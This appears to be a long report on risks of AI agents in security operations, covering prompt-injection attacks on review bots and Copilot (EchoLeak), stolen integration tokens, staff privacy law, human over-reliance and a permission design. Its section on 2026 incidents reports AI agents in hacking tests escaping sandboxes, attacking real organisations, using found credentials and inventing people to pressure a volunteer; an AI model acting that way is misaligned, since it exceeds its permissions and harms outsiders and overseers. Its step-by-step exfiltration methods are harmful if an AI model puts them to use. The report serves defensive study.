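Because CodeRabbit is a hosted service, it could repair its own server without any action by customers, but it didn't publish its account of the flaw until nearly seven months later. Customers who did not know about the flaw had no reason to check whether someone had changed their code. Amiet also writes that other vendors never replied to reports and that their products were still vulnerable in August 2025.

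### Which changes remove the danger

The most effective measure is to keep secrets away from any process that handles code changes proposed by strangers. Text planted in a change may still cause a bad review, but it can't extract a key. The table lists the drawbacks of this and other measures.

| Change | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Review outside proposals without secrets | Theft of keys | The reviewer can't call a paid AI service or post comments by itself |
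| Give the model only tools for reading | Running an outsider's commands | The model can't run tests to confirm a flaw |
| Run code checkers in isolation, with no network access | Theft through a checker, as at CodeRabbit | Checkers that need to download components may fail |
| Keep shared caches out of release builds | Moving from a bot to the publishing keys | A few minutes for each build |
| Issue a new publishing credential for each release | Later use of a stolen key | Work to change the release process |
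| Have a developer approve each outside proposal before the review | Attacks that start automatically | Delay, and a person's time |

A project can recover most of what it loses from the first change by dividing the work between two programs. One holds the AI key and passes requests to the model, and the other posts the finished review as plain text, so the model never handles the AI key or the credential used for posting. This takes more effort to set up than a ready-made workflow, which helps explain why projects give the agent the keys directly.

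Limiting the model to read-only access should do little harm to the review. PRGuard looks for evidence in the surrounding code, which doesn't require permission to change anything. But code in a private project is confidential, so even read access can be too broad. In *GitLost*, Levi showed that an issue in an organisation's public repository led an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows to reveal data from the organisation's private ones. An agent that answers the public should therefore be able to read only public repositories.

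Withholding secrets also fails if the cache remains shared. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* says that most developers considered it safe to run untrusted code with read-only access and no secrets until research on build caches showed otherwise. Issuing new credentials for each release prevents a thief from using a stolen key days later, which is what happened to Cline, but the project could still publish altered components from the cache with a valid credential.

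Requiring a developer's approval is the weakest of these protections against a careful attacker. Anthropic recommends it for outside contributors, and it would stop a stranger from starting the agent at will. But in the Copilot demonstration, a person assigned the issue to the agent, and the part of the issue that GitHub displayed looked harmless.

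## What is exposed when one system can read all the security data?

A system that can search all of a company's security data can reach valid passwords, private mail, staff movements and a list of the company's weak points. Outsiders can extract that data through the system, steal the keys it uses or break into its supplier. Employees can also misuse the system. The best-documented cases involve an office assistant and a sales chatbot, so they apply only partly to a security operations center.

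### What the records contain

Telemetry contains secrets that nobody meant to record. If a clerk types a password into the username box, the sign-in fails, and many systems log the failed username exactly as typed. The clerk's successful sign-in a few seconds later shows which account the password opens.

The exposed data can also include session tokens. A website gives the browser a token after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token can often take over the session without a password or sign-in code.

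| What the data contains | How it gets there | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Someone typed one into the wrong field or included it in a command that EDR recorded | Sign in as that person or program |
| Session tokens | Web logs and error reports sometimes include them | Take over an open session |
| Private mail | Staff reported it or a filter quarantined it | Read confidential business or imitate a real conversation |
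| Staff movements | Sign-in locations, door badges and calendars | Learn when someone is away and whom they meet |
| Unpatched weaknesses | The company scans its own machines for them | Choose a way in |
| The SOC's own work | Case notes, and lists of disabled rules and machines without EDR | See whether the SOC has noticed the intrusion |

Filters can remove some of these secrets before storage. A cloud key has a recognisable format, but a password in a username field can look like any other word, so a filter will easily miss it.

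### Why joining the sources makes a leak worse

Most of these records are of limited use to an attacker on their own. A list of unpatched servers doesn't let anyone sign in, and a password may be useless if the account also requires a code. A thief who had all the records could look for an account that needs no code, check that its owner is on holiday and choose a machine without EDR. An intruder would normally have to collect those facts inside the network, where each search risks raising an alert.

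Much security data was already in one place before AI, because SIEMs are built to collect logs. An AI assistant often adds mail, calendars, chat and source code, which many SIEMs never held. It also lets people search the data without knowing a query language, reads text that attackers wrote, and may send the records to more companies.

Wide access also has benefits. The AWS agent in SIR-Bench, which could read only one kind of log, escalated many false alarms about malicious files. A company that withholds data from its assistant will sometimes get worse verdicts as a result.

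### EchoLeak: one email to an office assistant

An outsider may be able to get data out of an assistant without breaking into any system. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the mail and files they can open. In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let one email make Copilot leak that data.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how an email attack on Copilot worked. The email contained instructions for Copilot, which had no effect until an employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal files. Copilot then put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, without the employee clicking on anything, and this sent the address and the data in it to the attacker's server.

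Microsoft had several safeguards, but each had a gap. Its filter for prompt injection let the email through because the text read like an ordinary request to a person. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The software loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses.

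Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and said there was no evidence that attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. That description is somewhat overstated, since the only known attack was the researchers' own demonstration. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, also notes that a dozen other products had already proved vulnerable to the same kind of attack. EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click from the user.

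The conditions for the attack are common in a SOC, although Copilot is not a SOC tool. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A SOC assistant needs the first two to do its job, so its safety depends heavily on restricting the third. Blocking every way out is difficult because the assistant may need to look up an unfamiliar web address or submit a file for analysis, and either request can carry data. Google's fix for Gemini Cloud Assist stopped it from showing working links, which blocked only one way out.

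The damage could also be greater with a SOC assistant, which may read records about everyone, whereas Copilot could read only what one employee could open. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside mail separate from internal documents in the text the model receives. This is harder in a SOC, where investigating a case often means comparing the attacker's text with internal records.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen access tokens

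A thief with the assistant's credentials can use its access without deceiving the model. Assistants usually connect to other systems with access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. A copied token generally works until it expires or someone cancels it.

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025. They stole the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

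From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruders got in with valid tokens from an application that the customers had approved, not through a flaw in Salesforce.

SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the thieves focused on secrets such as keys to AWS and to Snowflake, a data storage service. People had presumably pasted these into support requests and notes. One theft could therefore lead to others, and security telemetry would probably be an even better place to look for such secrets.

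Customers learned only gradually what had happened. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that in its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but did not mention that they had been stolen. Google disclosed the theft six days later. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then found the campaign also involved tokens for other services, including email. A company that had replaced only its Salesforce token could still have been exposed.

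Drift was a sales product, and the theft would have worked just as well without AI. The same risk arises in a SOC when one supplier holds tokens for many customers' systems. Those tokens could open the SIEM, EDR and mail instead of sales records. If the product can also contain threats, a thief might be able to isolate machines or lock accounts. The theft could also be harder to notice, because a SOC agent normally searches widely through sensitive records.

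### One supplier behind many SOCs

The Drift tokens came from the supplier, so even a customer with excellent security could lose data. A SOC's records may pass through several suppliers: the SIEM vendor, the company that sells the AI analyst, a cloud provider and the developer of the language model. Each may keep copies for some time. Competing AI analysts can run on the same developer's model, so a company that changes vendors may still depend on that developer.

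Model developers have had leaks too. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the data included 53 images that people had put into ChatGPT. The agents posted the images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links, and OpenAI was still trying to remove some of them when it disclosed the leak.

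A SOC with an ordinary business contract would probably not have been affected by this leak. The images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training, while OpenAI excludes business data from training unless an administrator opts in. But an analyst who pastes a log into a personal account may not have that protection. This could be common, since many practitioners in Crowley's survey used AI outside any defined workflow. A promise not to train on data also doesn't limit how long the provider stores it or who can read it.

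A company can avoid sending records to a model developer by running an open model itself. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, used open-source models when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. Running a model in-house takes hardware and skilled staff, and the company then has to secure the model's server and its stored records.

### What staff could ask about each other

An employee with permission to use the assistant can misuse it without stealing anything. Suppose an analyst wants to know what the clerk did on Tuesday afternoon. If the logs are separate, the analyst needs access to the door-badge records, sign-in records and mail system, and has to match the times by hand. The analyst can instead get a timeline by typing the question into an assistant that covers all three.

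The assistant can also answer questions that can't be answered from any single log, such as who seems to be looking for another job, who has been in touch with a union or who may be ill. The answers would be guesses, but a manager could act on them, and the employee might never learn about them.

Part of the risk depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. If it searches with its own account, a junior analyst could receive a summary of a mailbox they aren't allowed to open. If it searches with the analyst's permissions, it can reveal only what the analyst could already find, but much more quickly. However, the assistant can keep a record of every question in plain words, which makes snooping easier to recognise than it would be from a series of technical searches.

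### What data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of these records because they concern identifiable people. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. A SOC therefore doesn't normally need each employee's consent, which regulators tend to distrust anyway because staff can't easily refuse their employer.

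The GDPR also restricts the reuse of data. An employer that collects sign-in records to catch intruders can't freely use them to find out who starts work late. It must also limit the data to what the purpose requires. Looking up the clerk's calendar to check an impossible-travel alert is fairly easy to justify, but permanent access to everyone's calendar needs a stronger argument. Web and mail records can also reveal someone's health, religion or union membership, and the GDPR gives such data extra protection.

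The employer has to assess the effects of any processing that is likely to put people at high risk before starting it. The regulation specifically mentions new technologies, so an assessment of the old SIEM probably wouldn't be enough for an assistant that can search all staff activity. Employees can also generally ask for the personal data a company holds about them, which could include an AI-written summary of their behaviour.

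In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer dismissed after a company read private messages sent from a work account. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect the engineer's private life. Among other faults, the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned the engineer in advance how far its monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

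These rules don't prohibit plain-language searches of security data, but they make a search about a particular alert much easier to defend than an open question about a person. Employers in the United States generally have more freedom, although New York, for example, requires them to tell new staff about electronic monitoring.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

A model might also misuse its access without an outsider or employee telling it to. The closest evidence comes from tests of hacking ability in which AI agents attacked real organisations.

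In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and took them from its database. Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

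Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations, as it reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

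The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real but continued, while an internal research model stopped. Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside machines. One of these was a security company's malware scanner, which ran the package while checking it. This exposed the company's credentials to the model, which used them to reach more of the company's systems.

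The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

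Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to behave as intended. That explanation seems incomplete given AISI's results. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Mythos 5 still went beyond its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but the agent also overstepped when it had what it needed. AISI could not determine how far the agents believed that the people they targeted were fictional.

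Regulators are also examining these events. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU could open formal investigations of both companies as early as December.

### How much of this applies to a SOC agent

These incidents don't show that a SOC agent would misuse data in ordinary work, because the testers had told the models to break into something and had switched off filters that normally block hacking. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The test figures also can't serve as a failure rate for SOC agents. The rates in the two reviews range from six runs in 141,006 to ten in 122, and AISI's agents could reuse accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

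Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside tests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, some in real use. The count includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm.

How the models got past obstacles matters more for a SOC than the number of incidents. OpenAI found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. A SOC agent could find passwords and session tokens in the logs it reads, so even an agent with read-only access might use them to exceed its permissions. No published test cited here measures how often a SOC agent would do so.

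Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests. Those safeguards are meant to detect misuse such as hacking, and they may do less to stop an agent from misusing data it has permission to read. The leaked ChatGPT images are a closer parallel to that risk than the break-ins, because in that case the agents exposed data held on the developer's own systems. A SOC agent stuck on a suspicious document that contains a customer's records might similarly upload it to a public analysis site.

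Such behaviour can also go unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected its models' intrusions. AISI discovered its own incident because its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. The team noticed the traffic through general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked.

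## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Analysts do overrule the AI, mostly when they think it has raised a false alarm. There is much less evidence that they catch the attacks it misses, and in many set-ups they never see the alerts it dismisses. A busy SOC may also have only a minute or two for each review.

### Approval, interruption and review afterwards

A person can approve an action before the system carries it out, interrupt the system while it works, or review its decisions afterwards, and each of these checks catches different errors.

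| Form of review | Errors it can catch | Errors it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Locking the wrong account or isolating the wrong machine | A dismissed attack, because the system proposes no action |
| Power to interrupt | A mistake that unfolds slowly or repeats, such as a wave of lockouts | A single quick action, or anything that happens while nobody is watching |
| Review afterwards | Dismissed attacks and recurring mistakes, if the reviewer also checks closed alerts | Harm that occurred before the review |

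In the clerk's case, an agent that attributes the second sign-in to a VPN closes the alert without human approval, so the company could require approval for every lockout and still miss the thief. Reviewers who can interrupt an agent may also be too slow. Blackpoint's agent has suspended an account in 21 seconds, which leaves a person little chance to stop a mistake.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the system didn't flag. Human approval of the AI's actions guards only against errors of commission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people make both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Error rates from cockpits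 or hospitals therefore can't be applied to a SOC.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. As they hand more work to language models, these practitioners worry less about false positives and more about attacks being missed because people rely on the model too much. Over-reliance was one of five risks the interviewers had planned to discuss, so the interviews can't show how common the worry is.

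### 2.4 minutes per approval

An analyst who approves 200 actions in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each if they take no breaks and do no other work. Setting aside an hour for breaks and handover cuts this to 2.1 minutes.

In a university SOC that tested an AI agent in 2026, the fastest regular user took a median of 7.6 minutes to close a ticket with the agent's help. At that pace, 200 tickets would take about 25 hours. Reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would leave 2.4 minutes for each. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 7.6 minutes include interruptions and writing a report. Still, in 2.4 minutes a reviewer probably has time to read the AI's summary and check one or two facts, but not to repeat the investigation.

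Whether a team can review everything depends on its alert volume. Most of the teams using AI in Kohgadai's survey had a person review every verdict. Reviewing that survey's median of 100 alerts a day, at 7.6 minutes each, takes about 13 hours, or less than two shifts. Reviewing the 3,000 a day that Fuchs gives for enterprises takes 380 hours, or more than 47 shifts. Fuchs also cites a SANS finding that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up with their alerts.

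Spot checks take less time, but they have to be large to find missed attacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, Direct-Prompt missed 20 attacks. A perfect reviewer would have to re-examine about 1,400 of its dismissals, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those attacks. At 2.4 minutes each, that would take seven shifts.

### When the advice is wrong

The most direct test of over-reliance is to give people wrong advice and see whether they follow it. In Microsoft's trial, 46% of the analysts who saw the agent wrongly label an attack as harmless agreed with it.

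*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with people who were not security analysts. In one task, 34 people each sorted six emails, three alone and three with a language model they could question. In the other, 24 people each looked for intrusions in four samples of network traffic, two alone and two with a model. With the model's help, the share of phishing they caught rose from 91% to 94%, and the share of intrusions from 59% to 75%. Practice may explain part of the gain on intrusions, because everyone did that task alone first.

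Participants switched answers in 28 of the 42 cases where their first answer was wrong and the model's was right. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in eight cases, but they had few chances to make this mistake because the model's replies were wrong only 9% of the time in the phishing task and 13% in the intrusion task.

In the phishing task, the odds that a participant followed the model's advice were nearly five times as high when the advice was worded confidently. Some participants ignored cautious advice that was correct. The two models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, are old, but people may well react the same way to confident wording from newer ones.

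In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) secretly set a chatbot to give wrong advice on some security tasks. The 15 participants' trust in the chatbot was related to how well they knew the task and how confident they were in their own judgement. A reviewer's experience could therefore matter as much as the review procedure, though 15 people are too few to measure the effect.

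### The Cloud Security Alliance study

In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, tested 148 people with SOC or incident response experience. It randomly assigned them to use either Dropzone AI's product or ordinary tools. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Dropzone sponsored the study, but the CSA says the company had no influence on the content (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

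The group with AI finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of this group reached the right conclusion on the storage alert, compared with 68% of the group without AI. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), a trade site's account of the study, gives the group without AI 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures are probably correct, since they match its headline claim of "22–29%".

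Both groups skipped more steps on the second alert, but completeness fell by 16% with AI and by 29% without. CSA attributes the fall to fatigue. It could also be that the second alert was harder, although that would not explain why completeness fell less in the group with AI.

These results are good evidence that AI can help analysts with some investigations, but little evidence about over-reliance. Over-reliance appears when the AI is wrong, and CSA describes no alert that the product got wrong. Virtualization Review treats the two groups' equal confidence, 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, as a sign that analysts did not rely on the product too much. But confidence was evidently a poor guide to accuracy, since about a third of the unaided group's conclusions were wrong by CSA's figures.

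The study also left out dismissed alerts. Dropzone AI explains that both alerts represented cases that had already passed triage.

Liking a tool also does not show that it is accurate. After the test, 94% of the people who had used the product viewed AI more positively. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes research in which experts mostly preferred AI-assisted incident summaries, although more than half of the summaries needed factual corrections.

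### What analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, which monitors other companies' networks. The model had no access to the SOC's systems, so analysts pasted in whatever they wanted it to read.

About 31% of the queries concerned commands, usually what a command found on a machine would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves.

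That may be true, but an explanation can also contain a judgement. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour as well. If it described a harmful command as routine maintenance, the analyst could reach the wrong verdict without asking GPT-4 for one. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right or whether analysts made better decisions. Their finding applies to a chatbot that waits for questions, whereas a triage agent attaches a verdict to every alert.

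### 108 tickets in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) recorded what analysts did with an AI agent's verdicts on real alerts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC during the 14-month project, and the team built the agent, called the Companion. It could search the SOC's data but not change anything, and it drafted a closing report for each ticket. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

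The analysts reused some or all of the draft text on 98 tickets (91%) but kept the verdict on only 72 (67%). So they often copied the Companion's evidence but rejected its conclusion. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows which way they changed the verdicts.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a milder verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
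|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

Analysts changed 36 of the Companion's verdicts, 34 of them to a milder one, and never overturned a benign verdict. Many of the changes were probably right. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved a web tunnelling service. The Companion had no way to know that students often run this service on the campus network. On another ticket, the Companion reported malware on a machine only because the alert linked to a web page about that malware, and the analyst rejected the finding.

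Banstola and colleagues suggest that these results ease the concern about analysts trusting AI too much. That seems fair for false alarms, but the results can't show whether it is also true for missed attacks, because nobody independently rechecked the 38 benign tickets. All of them may have been harmless. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have avoided the difficult ones.

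On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty and closed the case as benign. Later reviewers would not see that uncertainty in the reports, so they would have less reason to re-examine the cases.

Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. In one of those messages, an analyst asked where a web address had come from and discovered that the Companion had invented it. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, but it looked like the real findings around it. It was the only invented evidence that the researchers found.

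### What helps a reviewer disagree

Analysts were at first unwilling to accept the Companion's written search results, because a model can make up text. On 28 May, the researchers added screenshots of the pages its tools had consulted. Analysts had used the Companion on three tickets in the previous four weeks, but they used it on nearly half of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the recorded period. Later changes to the report layout probably helped too. This shows that screenshots made analysts more willing to use the Companion, but not that analysts caught more of its errors. A screenshot can't reveal a search that the Companion never ran, and AIDA's separate AI reviewers had the same limitation.

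**Reasons that can be checked.** Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 12 analysts and 12 graduate students 16 simulated alerts each, with four styles of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
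| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The difference between the last two could be chance. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, so a readable explanation is not enough. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A statement such as "the clerk's laptop connected to the VPN at 9.48" is easy to check because an analyst can look up one record, but "the activity is consistent with normal travel" is not. Rajhans's test was small and had no group without AI, and its published results don't separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

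*Trusting the Tool* cites research on AI-assisted decisions in which people relied less on the AI when they had to give their own answer before seeing its recommendation. Having SOC analysts do this for every alert would use up much of the time the AI is meant to save, so it is better suited to a sample of alerts.

A SOC can also insert alerts with deliberately wrong verdicts and count how many its reviewers catch. Bono used planted errors to measure analysts' diligence, but did not test whether planting them regularly would make analysts more careful. The planted errors would have to include threats wrongly marked as harmless, or reviewers would practise only on false alarms.

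*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate alerts.

### Do analysts lose skill?

Good reviewers need experience, and many analysts get it from triage. The university SOC's managers gave the Companion only to people who had worked there for at least six months, so that users would be more likely to notice its mistakes. Those analysts knew from earlier tickets which odd traffic was normal on campus. Dropzone says its product already automates Tier 1 triage completely. If new analysts never do that work, a SOC may eventually run short of people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

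The fear that relying on AI will erode analysts' skills is reasonable but mostly unproven so far. Rapid7 (2026) lists eroding skills among the risks in its summary of a survey of 500 security professionals, but a survey of opinions can't show that skills have declined. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who got fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. One of the university analysts said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That shows dependence, but the analyst might still do the work well without it.

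The counterargument is that AI takes over the dull work and frees analysts for harder cases. The same analyst said the time saved allowed "going more in depth on the ticket". Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users saved 30–50% of their time, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The study did not measure whether analysts used the time to investigate more thoroughly.

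Some evidence also suggests that people learn from AI. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, participants who started with the model did better when they later worked alone. But scores also rose among those who started alone, so practice could explain the improvement. Each person also judged only six emails.

None of these studies tested analysts' unaided skill before and after months of working with AI, so the evidence on both sides is weak. A SOC could reduce the risk by having junior analysts investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the AI's verdict. They would keep practising triage, and they might find attacks the AI dismissed, which analysts can't catch by only approving its proposed actions. At Kohgadai's median of 45 minutes per investigation, ten alerts a day would take one analyst nearly a full shift.

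## Which permissions, tests and rules keep these systems in check?

Strict permissions can prevent an AI agent from running an attacker's command or shutting down a vital server, but they can't prevent it from dismissing a real attack. Measuring how often that happens requires testing, and even if an audit of 3,000 dismissed alerts finds no real attacks, the agent may still have dismissed many. Most official guidance on these agents is voluntary. Binding duties come mainly from data-protection and cybersecurity law and apply first to the company that uses the agent.

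### A design for a mid-sized company

Suppose a company has 800 employees and receives 100 alerts a day, the median in Kohgadai's survey. Its analysts work from 8.00 to 18.00, and one is on call at night. The company splits the work between an agent that reads and an ordinary program that acts:

1. The agent searches the telemetry and fills in a form with its verdict, the records that support it and any action it proposes. It has no tools for changing anything.
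2. The action service, which contains no language model, checks the form. It accepts only a fixed list of actions and looks up the target in the company's own inventory.
3. If the action could do serious harm, the service asks an analyst to approve it.
4. The service obtains a credential that works for five minutes and only for that action. It carries out the action and starts a timer to reverse it.
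5. A separate logging system records every step. Neither the agent nor the service can change or delete its entries.

The actions in the table are examples. A real company would set its own limits by weighing the harm a mistake could do against the loss that quick containment prevents.

| Action | Approval | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| End an ordinary account's open sessions | None | Nothing to undo |
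| Isolate a workstation | None for the first three in an hour, then an analyst | Automatic release after four hours |
| Block an outside domain | None, unless the company relies on the site | Automatic release after 24 hours |
| Disable an ordinary account | An analyst by day, none at night | Automatic release after four hours |
| Act on a server or an administrator's account | An analyst at all times | The analyst sets the time |
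| Shut down a domain controller | The service always refuses | – |

In the clerk's case, the agent finds that someone registered a new phone number for sign-in codes just after the second sign-in. It proposes ending the sessions and disabling the account, and cites the two records. The service confirms that both records exist and concern the clerk. It ends the sessions at once and, because it is daytime, refers the decision on disabling the account to an analyst.

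### What each part stops and what it costs

The reading agent has no tools for making changes, so it can't run a command that an attacker planted in a log. IANS recommends keeping agents that read logs away from identity systems, domain settings and live systems. The agent in this design also has no internet access, and analysts see its reports as plain text without links or images, which blocks the easiest ways to leak data. These restrictions make it less capable of investigating, because it can't open a suspicious page or look up a domain registered an hour ago. A separate isolated service or an analyst has to do that.

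David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses a stricter rule in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He repeats a suggestion from two software developers that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Taken literally, the rule would stop an agent that reads a stranger's web request from reading any internal records, so it could investigate very little. The design applies the rule to the agent's actions but still lets it read internal records.

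The action service blocks any command that is not on its list of allowed commands, and any action against a protected machine. In Addington's tests with planted text or false evidence, the full checks reduced harmful or incorrect actions from 22% to zero, while only requiring the agent to use a set format reduced them to 18%. The full checks took an average of 54 milliseconds, compared with two to five seconds for the model to respond, but they also blocked 6% of valid actions. The service also can't take an unusual step that a new kind of attack might require.

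The agent can still propose a permitted action against the wrong person. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can reach. This company would therefore ask, for each action, whether it could tolerate an attacker choosing the target. It could tolerate an attacker who can isolate three laptops an hour, but not one who can isolate any server.

A thief can do little with a credential that expires after five minutes, whereas the Drift intruders used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Giving the agent and the service their own identities also keeps their actions distinct from those of staff. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends both measures. It also recommends checking permission at every request, because a permission checked only at start-up may no longer be justified later. However, if the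 system that issues credentials fails or an intruder disables it, the service can't contain an attack, so the company needs an emergency account that only people can use.

Human approval can stop the most damaging wrong actions, but reviewers often accept a wrong verdict, and when the agent dismisses an attack, they get no proposal to review. The Australian guidance says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that made this decision could label a dangerous action as routine. Approval also slows the response. If the on-call analyst takes 20 minutes to wake up, log in and read the case, most of the 29-minute average breakout time has gone.

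A timer that automatically reverses a response, such as isolating a machine, stops a mistake made on Friday night from lasting until Monday. But it lets a real intruder back in if nobody has looked at the case, so the service has to call the on-call analyst well before the time runs out. The timer should run on the isolated machine itself, since a release command may not reach it. Some effects remain after a reversal, such as lost orders from customers who bought elsewhere.

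A hijacked agent can't hide its actions if it can't edit the log. The log needs to include the text the agent read, its searches, the version of the rules in force and the name of anyone who approved an action. It should also include refused requests. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack and that their failed attempts can reveal it early. The log takes storage and staff time, and it will collect the same passwords and private details as the telemetry. It also contains any text the attacker planted, so a second AI that summarises the log could be deceived too.

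None of these parts stops the agent from dismissing an attack, because that requires only permission to read. The company therefore has to measure how often the agent makes that mistake.

### Tests before the agent goes live

A vendor's demonstration can't show how an agent handles a particular company's staff, software and habits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) therefore tells organisations to test AI tools in their own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity.

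The safest first test is to run the agent silently. It judges every alert, but analysts work as usual without seeing its verdicts. A second analyst then examines the cases where the agent and the first analyst disagree. In 30 days, the company would collect 3,000 verdicts, enough for a good estimate of how many harmless alerts the agent escalates.

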